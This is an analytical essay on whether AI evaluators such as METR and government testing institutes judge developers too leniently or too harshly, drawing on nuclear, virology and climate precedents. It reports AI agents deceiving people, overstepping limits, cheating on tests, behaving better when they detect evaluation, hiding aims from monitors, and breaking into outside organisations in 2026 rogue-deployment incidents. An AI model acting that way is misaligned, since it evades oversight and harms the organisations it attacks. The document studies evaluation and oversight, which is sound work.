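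Expertise and personal ties shift scores by similar amounts in opposite directions. Moving from the closest to the most distant specialist raised the score by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, while moving from a former co-author to a stranger lowered it by about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that an insider who is both a specialist and a friend could be nearly neutral on average. Removing only the friendship, for example by bringing in a specialist from another country, would then make the verdicts harsher. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra faults the specialist finds matter.

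The historical cases combined these kinds of closeness in different ways. "Not shown" means that the record doesn't establish the point.

| Episode | Same topic | Personal ties | Identified with the body judged | Dependent on it | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, emergency cooling, 1971–73 | Yes | Not shown | Yes, it promoted the reactors | Yes, to get reactors built | Lenient |
| Rickover, naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes, he ran the programme | Little | Strict |
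| INPO, Peach Bottom, 1980s | Yes | Not shown | With the industry as a whole | Yes, for funds | Strict |
| NRC, Davis-Besse, 2001 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for information | Lenient |
| Japan's regulators before Fukushima | Less expert than the companies | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, for expertise | Lenient |
| NSABB, bird-flu papers, March 2012 | Some members | Not shown | Not shown | On NIH, which had funded the work | Disputed |
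| NIH staff, Wuhan grant, 2016 | Some | Working contact | Their institute had chosen the project | Yes, for information | Lenient |
| IPCC authors | Yes | Yes | They judge a hazard, not a body | On governments, for approval and careers | Mixed |

All four lenient overseers in the table depended on the bodies they judged, usually for information. INPO was strict although the companies it judged funded it. If its inspectors were loyal to the industry as a whole and not to any one company, they resembled the auditors in Bamber and Iyer's study who identified with their profession and gave way less often.

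Eight episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and most were recorded because something went wrong or someone took an unusual stand.

### The experiment nobody has run

A column for shared concern would probably read "yes" in most rows, because nearly all these overseers worried about accidents, pandemics or warming. The table therefore can't show whether the worry changed their verdicts. None of the studies tests this either. Members of Teplitskiy's schools of thought share ideas about good evidence, not a fear. The auditors identified with a company, and the IPCC authors shared an employer or a government with the people who sent comments. A wrong approval could not have killed anyone in any of the studies, so they are weak evidence about reviewers who consider one kind of mistake far worse than the other.

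An experiment could test whether shared concern changes a reviewer's verdict. Qualified reviewers would read safety reports from an invented developer whom they will never meet or work for. All would receive the same technical evidence, with serious faults planted in some reports. Half, chosen at random, would also read a page in which the developer's staff describe their fear of a catastrophe, and the other half would read an equally long page about the company's history. Reviewers would answer questions about their own fears before reading. Afterwards, each would estimate the chance that the design was dangerous and decide whether to approve it.

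Recording each reviewer's risk estimate as well as their verdict would separate trust from severity, whose effects can cancel out if only approvals are recorded. If frightened reviewers gave lower risk estimates when the developer also sounded frightened, they would be trusting people who share their concern. If they refused designs at risk estimates that other reviewers accepted, their fear would be making them severe.

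The test would need about 100 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between rejection rates of 7.1% and 20.4%. It would need about 900 in each group to detect a difference between 15% and 20%. Boudreau and colleagues obtained 2,130 scores by asking each of 142 people to judge 15 proposals, and a similar design might work for reactors or virus research. It would be harder to use for AI, because few people are qualified to evaluate the most capable models.

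Even a clear result would not settle whether frightened developers deserve extra trust, because a test with an invented developer can't show how careful real ones are.

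## Which of the three precedents AI evaluators resemble

Without an experiment of that kind, critics judge AI evaluators mostly by who they are, and reach opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same person. According to his official biography from NIST (2024), the US government's standards agency, Paul Christiano ran a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models with what people want, and later launched the testing project that became part of METR. In April 2024 he joined the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body inside NIST. Some people objected that he feared AI too much to judge it fairly, while others cite him as evidence that evaluators are too friendly with the companies.

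### Too close to the developers

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* is by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Leading AI experts warned of extinction in 2023 but agree on little else, including how likely it is. Given that disagreement, the adviser thinks companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. Evaluations instead put the burden of proof on the public, because a company may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. An earlier post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, makes the same objection, that people then assume a model is safe whenever the testers find nothing.

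An evaluation that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that a model is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), one fundamental limitation of testing is that it cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. The UK institute says that it does not aim to designate any system "safe".

But weak evidence can be enough, depending on the stakes. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and testers expose 6 of the 10 and never accuse a safe one. Of the 94 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 4%. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as blocking a safe one should release all 94, because they should block a model only if its chance of being dangerous is above 10%. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad has a threshold of about 2%, and should block every model until its developer produces better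 evidence. The dispute over the burden of proof is therefore largely about how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one, and a person who expects extinction will put that ratio very high.

The adviser also denies that evaluators are independent. Insiders told the adviser that they can't criticise a company publicly without losing access to its models. The essay then lists the staff ties:

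- METR's chief executive had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the only other person in the leadership section of its website had worked at OpenAI.
- Two of Apollo Research's co-founders left for Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models and wants to use what it learns to build better ones. A couple of Apollo's staff had worked at OpenAI, and another left for Google DeepMind. Apollo's early funder, Open Philanthropy, had also funded OpenAI.
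- Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Christopher Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.
- Christiano had once shared a house with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic too.

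The adviser is concerned about the whole pattern, not any one person's honesty. People from one culture will worry about the same failures and test for the same things. They will also have to defend their findings to friends at the companies, and could miss out on their next job if they are critical. The shared culture and friendships match Kwak's channels of identity and relationships, and the risk to their jobs adds dependence.

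### What the ties prove

In the comments, one reader pointed out that the European Union, California and New York already have AI laws, and believed that evaluators had helped to get them passed. Another noted that the European code of practice requires outside evaluation of the most serious risks. On this view, evaluators are making regulation possible, since lawmakers can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to run. A third commenter compared this with American drug regulation, which grew for decades before Congress in 1962 made manufacturers prove that a drug was safe and effective. The comparison supports the view that evaluators are a step toward regulation, but it also supports the adviser's goal, because the burden of proof ended up with the manufacturers.

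The same commenter defended the movement of staff by arguing that expertise is scarce, and cited Wall Street and its regulators to show that such movement is normal. This example weakens the defence, because Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture to explain why bank regulators were so lenient before 2007. Scarce expertise is a good reason to hire insiders, but it doesn't show that they will be impartial.

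Commenters also thought the adviser had relied on guilt by association. Christiano and Amodei had shared the house nine years earlier, and people can disagree with their housemates. The adviser answered that anything that makes a conclusion more likely is evidence, and that ties are useful evidence because people can hide what they do more easily than whom they know.

A tie to a developer is weaker evidence of leniency when such ties are also common among fair evaluators. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that an evaluator is lenient, and 90% of lenient evaluators have close friends at a developer. If 80% of fair evaluators do too, learning of a friendship should raise the observer's estimate only to about 33%. If only 20% of fair evaluators do, the estimate should rise to about 66%. The first case is closer to the truth in a small field where nearly everyone knows everyone. So the scarcity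 of experts makes ties hard to avoid and also makes them poor evidence about any one evaluator. One commenter wanted a competent testing group from entirely outside the circle. Such a group would be valuable partly because others could compare its findings with the insiders'.

Published reports rarely help readers judge evaluators' ties to AI developers. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed who had selected the evaluators and who paid them. The average was 0.15, the lowest of their nine measures. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and the government institutes scored zero. These scores do not measure how fair the tests were.

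### Primed to find danger

The opposite complaint became public before Christiano started work. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to the movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of the movement also say that its focus on extinction distracts from present harms such as biased software.

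The report rested on at least two anonymous sources, and Ars Technica later found no public sign that anyone at NIST was leaving. The staff's reported objections and the press coverage concerned Christiano's associations and his remark about a 50% chance of "doom", not any test he had run badly. According to a social media post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, he meant the chance once AI reached human-level intelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) left out that condition. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but said he understood why measurement scientists were uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks".

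Politicians soon moved both institutes away from the language of safety. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud (Kyle (2025) also listed child sexual abuse). The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to Fortune (2025), while its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always concentrated on security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. So Britain ruled out work on bias, which critics of effective altruism had wanted to protect, and kept the work on catastrophic risks.

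The American change came that June, with harsher words. In the US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security. The institute had never regulated anybody, because companies worked with it by agreement. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick described the centre as a place where people would "voluntarily go". He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", but his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which overlap with the work Kaushik had thought Christiano qualified to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Christiano was still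 head of AI safety there in July 2026, so an administration hostile to talk of AI safety had kept him for more than a year.

The most substantial criticism came from inside the UK institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took it for a new phrase. The ape researchers lived with their animals, collected impressive anecdotes and seldom checked whether the signs could have occurred by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped that his chimpanzee Nim would interpret for wild apes, recorded every session and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without noticing. Funding for such work dried up after he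 published.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming has similar faults, such as missing control conditions and language that treats models as people. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters", then counted it as scheming when the model disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. They conclude that the evidence can't support strong claims either way. They also say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

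David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the paper showed that evaluations were "effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The paper accuses researchers of poor methods and wishful interpretation, but not of seeking headlines. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers skipped basic rigour and cherry-picked results. Krier works for a company that evaluators test, but his criticism is close to the paper's.

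This is better evidence of a bias towards alarm than anything in the argument over Christiano, because it concerns what researchers did. But it covers only part of the field. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. Most of their complaints are about propensity, where researchers have to interpret a model's motives. Testing whether a model can break into a computer requires less interpretation. The complaints also came from evaluators who shared the field's worry, including Summerfield, whose career the ControlAI adviser cites as a sign of closeness to the industry.

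A reply to the adviser's essay shows that the temptation to exaggerate is real, though it comes from one anonymous reader who may never have tested a model. The commenter suggested that people who hear that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe may grow complacent and later regret it, so it might be more cooperative to selectively share information that alarms them. This is Schneider's dilemma again, and the commenter conceded that the argument was not "a solid basis for decision making".

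### Charges against developers

A company that warns about its own product has motives that an evaluator lacks. The warning advertises how powerful the product is, and rules written in response may burden smaller or foreign competitors more than the company itself. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in July 2026 Sacks, by then out of office, argued that regulation should address security risks and not shield American AI companies from foreign competition. His concern is commercial advantage, and METR would gain no market share if Congress restricted Chinese models.

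The two kinds of charge can still affect each other, because a trusting evaluator may repeat the developer's mistakes. Trust makes the evaluator lenient if the developer understates a danger and severe if the developer exaggerates it. Closeness to developers therefore doesn't predict leniency unless one also knows whether the developers understate or exaggerate danger, and people who accuse the companies of fear-mongering should expect evaluators close to those companies to be alarmist.

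The dismissal of Collin Burns shows how easily officials mix up the two. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April 2026 and lost the job after four days, before he could produce a verdict that anyone could judge. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him on realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Officials may have feared that he would favour Anthropic or that he shared its view of the dangers, or they may have disliked the company.

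### Five points of comparison

AI evaluators are more like virus reviewers than reactor regulators or climate scientists, but the match is loose, and the American government's centre is more like the nuclear agencies.

| | Commitment | Depends on | Power to stop things | When errors show | Whom they embarrass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulators | Nuclear power, in many cases | Owners for facts, politicians for budgets | Yes | After an accident, often years later | The agency, mainly for accidents |
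| Virus reviewers | Research that might prevent pandemics | Applicants for facts, NIH for referrals | Over federal funding, though the NSABB only advises | Rarely | Often nobody, if the names are secret |
| Climate scientists | Understanding a hazard, often limiting it | Governments for funds and approval | No | Within decades | Whoever raised a false alarm |
| AI evaluators | Mixed, often unstated | Developers for access, governments for funds and permission to publish | Not in the US or UK | Missed abilities quickly, forecasts of catastrophe perhaps never | Evaluators for false alarms, developers first for misses |

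**Commitment.** The adviser complains that evaluators hide what they believe. A Google search for "extinction" found no results on the UK institute's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. This count is crude because it would miss phrases like "global catastrophe", which appears in the METR mission statement that the essay quotes. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator wants AI to go ahead carefully or not at all. CAISI's position is clearer. Lutnick told it to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, to act as the industry's main contact in government, and to guard against foreign rules he considered burdensome. That is close to the AEC's task under the 1954 Act of both promoting and protecting.

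Private evaluators depend on developers for information, much as the NRC depended on FirstEnergy for information about its reactor lid, except that the NRC could order an inspection. CAISI depends more on the White House. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's testing agreements with three companies from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Burns's successor left after three months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House.

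By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House or the industry's allies could mute its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre, which a developer might do because it wants a serious overseer or because it expects a lenient one.

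The adviser knew of no model that an outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's results had little influence and that nobody in government or at the companies has to listen to it. The UK institute also lacks regulatory powers, though it has more influence on other agencies. Evaluators are therefore in much the same position as the NSABB, which could only recommend what to do about the bird-flu papers. They can be lenient or severe in how they describe a danger, but they can't block a model themselves.

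One argument for expecting severity is that overseers who fear a disaster refuse more often because refusing prevents it. This argument is weaker for evaluators who can't refuse. They can only publicize their concerns, and the developer may then withdraw their access. A worried evaluator might still accept that risk, but might also keep quiet in order to see the next model, which could be more dangerous.

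If evaluators report that a model can't do something, any user who finds a better way to prompt it can prove them wrong, perhaps within weeks of release. Climate scientists had to wait decades for a comparable check, and the virus reviewers' estimates of benefit have hardly had one. Quick correction should make evaluators careful about making reassuring claims about capability. A forecast that models will one day scheme against their makers is much harder to refute, because the forecaster can always say it hasn't happened yet. This suggests that evaluators are more likely to exaggerate about propensity than about capability, which is roughly where Summerfield and colleagues found the evidence weak.

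**Embarrassment.** Soon after *Lessons from a Chimp* came out, critics named and attacked researchers who study AI scheming. When a released model does harm, by contrast, the public blames its maker first, and the evaluator can say that it had limited time and promised nothing. Hansen's colleagues faced similar pressure and feared a false alarm more than a missed danger. Such pressure would push an evaluator towards understatement even if all its staff were frightened. The pressure on CAISI has changed since June, because nobody outside government can check a report it doesn't publish. The P3CO panel's secrecy had the same effect.

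### Fear as a reason to go easy

The strongest similarity with virology is that people can cite fear of the harm as a reason to do the work that risks causing it. In the exchange over Goodfire, one commenter said that people may justifiably build better AI systems if they expect these to be safer than what somebody else would have built. Anthropic has long given a similar reason for developing frontier models. The adviser dismisses such reasons as moral colouring, and reads "we build capabilities for The Good" as "we build capabilities".

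The arithmetic is the same as for virus experiments. Here a is the chance that a careful developer's model causes a catastrophe, and b is how much keeping that developer at the frontier lowers the chance that someone else's model causes one. Going ahead makes sense if b is greater than a, however much anyone fears the catastrophe.

Misplaced trust does more damage in AI evaluation than in virology. A virus reviewer who trusted Daszak underestimated a, the chance of an accident. An AI evaluator who thinks a developer is more careful than it is will underestimate a and also overestimate b, the benefit of keeping that developer in front, because that benefit comes entirely from the developer being more careful than the others. Suppose the evidence puts a at 3 in 1,000 and b at 2 in 1,000, so the developer should stop. If misplaced trust shifts each estimate by 1 in 1,000, the evaluator will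 put a at 2 in 1,000 and b at 3 in 1,000, and will want the developer to continue.

The size of b also depends on the evaluator's powers. A regulator that could stop every developer would have little reason to spare the careful one, since it could stop the rivals too. A voluntary evaluator can damage only the companies that let it in, which are likely to be the more careful ones. So a frightened evaluator with no authority has the most reason to be lenient, and authority over all developers would remove much of that reason even if nobody's beliefs changed. But that authority would not cover foreign developers, so the argument for sparing the careful domestic company would hold for as long as foreign rivals were close behind.

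Nobody can count the catastrophes that a careful developer's lead has prevented, just as nobody can count the pandemics that the bird-flu papers prevented. An observer could more easily check whether rivals slow down when the careful developer does, and whether they copy its precautions. If its releases mostly make rivals hurry, b is negative and the argument counts against the developer.

The argument shows how an evaluator could become lenient, but it is not evidence that any has. The adviser's essay describes people whose dependence on access keeps them silent, and gives no case of an evaluator softening a finding to help a careful company win. Fear also leads many people to the opposite policy. The adviser shares the evaluators' worry and wants to ban superintelligence development, much as Osterholm shared the virologists' fear of pandemics but objected to their experiments.

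### Where the climate comparison fails

Like climate scientists, AI evaluators have been accused of alarmism and have no power to stop anything. The comparison works fairly well for the part of their job that involves measuring a hazard. Climate scientists forecast temperature well despite their worry, and colleagues who shared that worry helped correct the field's misuse of the highest emissions scenario. The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues is an early sign that evaluators can correct themselves in the same way.

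But evaluators also judge organisations, often ones whose staff they know, and a tester who reports on a safeguard may be assessing the work of former colleagues. Evaluators also have to decide whether to believe a developer's promise to fix a fault or watch for misuse. For judging organisations, the NIH emails about the Wuhan experiments are more informative than temperature forecasts.

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary conversations with high sensitivity. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make an honest evaluator look lenient, whatever the evaluator's beliefs or friendships.

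Developers can change a model after reading the evaluator's report, too. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. If the companies fixed them, the warnings prevented whatever attacks would have confirmed them, and a critic who sees no attacks may conclude that the testers exaggerated the danger.

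## What AI evaluators' published verdicts show

What an evaluator writes about its friends' work matters more than the friendships themselves. METR has several times reviewed documents in which Anthropic argued that its AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Each time, METR set out Anthropic's claim, its own objections and its own conclusion, so readers can look for signs of leniency.

### Three reviews of one company

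The first document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of sabotage from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harm that a model does on its own initiative and that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by spoiling safety research or hiding a flaw in computer code. One of the report's four authors was Holden Karnofsky, a former housemate of Paul Christiano, whose testing project became part of METR. If personal ties make reviewers lenient, this was a likely place to see it.

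For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read the unredacted report, interviewed Anthropic staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on it. Their main objection was that a model might pursue harmful aims without mentioning them in its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. They thought this unlikely in models of such limited ability and agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their notes, and that it had noticed its internal confusion about this only because METR asked.

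METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers the newer model Claude Opus 4.6, is harsher. METR doubted Anthropic's tests of the model's aims because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do, since the main evidence was a small survey of the company's own employees.

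In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's main objections | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | The models might have harmful aims that they never write down | Agreed |
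| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | The model may recognise tests; little evidence of the limits of its abilities | Agreed, but with less confidence if the model had not already been in public use for weeks |
| May 2026, Opus 4.6 | Risk from automated research very low | Weak survey; no account of research speeding up before AI fully takes it over | Agreed because of other evidence; would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's alone |

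The conclusions barely changed, but METR rated the individual claims lower in March than in October. In October it agreed fully with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly with the other two. In March it agreed fully with 9 of 15, mostly with five, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. It found significant problems in the reasoning behind 3 claims in October and 8 in March.

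Part of that difference comes from timing, because the October marks apply to a report that Anthropic had already revised after METR commented on it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. For the March and May reviews, METR published its opinion of both the original document and the revised one, so a developer could no longer keep a criticism out of the published review by correcting the text.

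METR sometimes took Anthropic's word. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR's uncertainty fell substantially when Anthropic said its staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR was warier when Anthropic told it that one experiment had flaws and had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task. It became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. In the emails that became public, the NIH staff who caught Peter Daszak's error about the Wuhan safety committee in 2016 show no sign of having trusted the rest of his letter less.

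### A weak argument for a conclusion that may be true

In May METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Agreeing was not lenient given the evidence METR had when it wrote, even though it objected to Anthropic's argument. METR stated this objection plainly in the summary and repeated it after seeing Anthropic's planned changes, in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

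Some of this evidence can't exist before a release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR was reassured in March and May partly because people had been using the model without disaster. A regulator that accepted such evidence would have to approve a model first and justify the approval afterwards. The AEC did something similar with Detroit Edison's breeder reactor in 1956. METR can't block a release, so its agreement did not authorize this one. But a reader who sees only that METR agreed could easily think that Anthropic had proved its case before release.

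The value of uneventful weeks as evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause a noticeable incident. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause an incident in its first weeks 90% of the time, a quiet start lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 9%. Sabotage is closer to the second case because, as METR itself argued in October, a model with bad aims might hide its abilities while it waited for better opportunities. METR's March summary still gave some weight to the quiet weeks, but it is hard to tell how much, because METR wrote only that it would otherwise have been "less confident".

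Uneventful months are better evidence about automated research, because someone would probably notice a model that could replace a company's researchers, though the public might not. In May METR objected that Anthropic had ignored the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. In November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. METR concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

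If so, the acceleration had begun before Anthropic wrote the report that METR reviewed in May. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see in the models Anthropic had released and becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are added. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR may well have been right in May that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. But the public evidence that reassured METR could hardly have revealed the acceleration that METR had accused Anthropic of ignoring.

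Three agreements in a row are also weak evidence about METR's standards. If developers' claims are usually right and a fair reviewer would accept nine in ten of them, that reviewer would accept three in a row 73% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 30% chance that METR accepts every claim should raise that only to about 37%. METR's verdict on a claim that later turned out to be false would be a much better test.

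### Four companies and the terms they got

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether the companies' AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It expected the situation to get considerably worse within months.

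According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. The companies' monitoring caught many instances, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

METR published an account of the terms, and some of them were poor. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Suppose that six companies had joined, three of them had serious problems, and two of those three had quietly left. The public would have seen a report on four companies, one with serious problems, and would have put the rate at one in four instead of one in two. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a silent exit would leave no public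 evidence.

The companies could also make METR remove or anonymise their private information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It also had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, which METR did not flag individually. Since those claims were mostly worrying, the published version was probably milder than the draft.

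In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful writers routinely cut such claims, but doing so is fair only if flattering claims had to pass the same test. METR mentions no flattering claims that it cut for this reason.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. INPO, by contrast, encouraged comparisons in private by making the power companies' chief executives answer to one another for poor grades. A company with weak monitoring is under much less pressure to improve it if neither its rivals nor the public can identify the company.

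These terms were still better than METR's usual ones, because the four companies had no right to approve the published report. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made only minor edits in response. By contrast, METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The same condition applied in November 2025, when METR called another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a "low-risk incremental improvement". Approval didn't remove everything awkward, since the June evaluation still said that METR's measurement of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

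METR attributes the compromises to its need for strong working relationships with the companies, which is a form of dependence. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Money is a smaller problem. METR lives on donations, takes no payment for this work, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and donations cannot buy it access to unreleased ones.

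Nothing in METR's account of the compromises suggests that it believed a company's assurances because the staff sounded worried about AI, as it might have if a shared outlook had made it lenient. METR's commitment to outside assessment, which it wants the whole industry to adopt, fits the compromises better. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers produce the evidence together with METR. If the pilot had collapsed because one company walked out, that plan would have been set back, much as a failed safety test would have set back Milton Shaw's breeder reactor at the AEC. People who want a project to succeed will put up with a lot to keep it going. METR may also have been right to compromise, because the likely alternative was no report, and it told readers about its compromises, whereas the health department would not even name the P3CO panel's members.

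### Harsher critics of the developers' own tests

Others who share METR's worries have criticized the companies much more harshly. One reviewed the developers' own reports on dangerous abilities in 2025 and complained that most did not explain why the results implied safety. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they were not already giving it.

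Poor testing also made some models look weaker than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%, although the model was not dangerous. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing it several attempts instead of one. On another set of research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 for METR, but cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

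In that last case, the supposedly friendly evaluator found more than twice as much ability as the developer had found. An evaluator who relied on the companies' figures would have repeated their understatements in good faith. This is a reason to put more weight on the tests METR runs itself than on its opinions of a company's report, for which it has to rely largely on what the company provides.

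### Earlier verdicts and the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its investigation, which it lists as a partnership, on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

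Two months before the attack, METR warned that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments and that more robust ones would soon become much more plausible. The attack fits that warning fairly well but not exactly, because OpenAI had started these agents itself, though nobody had authorised what they did. "Small" looks too mild for 700 agents, but METR was describing the agents of February and March.

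METR had also judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. The July incident is consistent with that judgment, but it also shows that the judgment offers little comfort, because a company must first have a reason to investigate, and OpenAI seems to have got its reason from the victim, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

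Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Anadolu Agency reported that the first three involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests going back to April. METR's verdict in March was about Opus 4.6, though METR mostly agreed that the risk would also be low for sufficiently similar models. That verdict concerned catastrophes, so the break-ins, which were not catastrophic, do not refute it. But METR had also written in March that some minor misbehaviour had escaped Anthropic's tests and that there might be more, and later events have supported that objection more than they have supported the tests.

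Anthropic's first explanation was more lenient toward its models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position.

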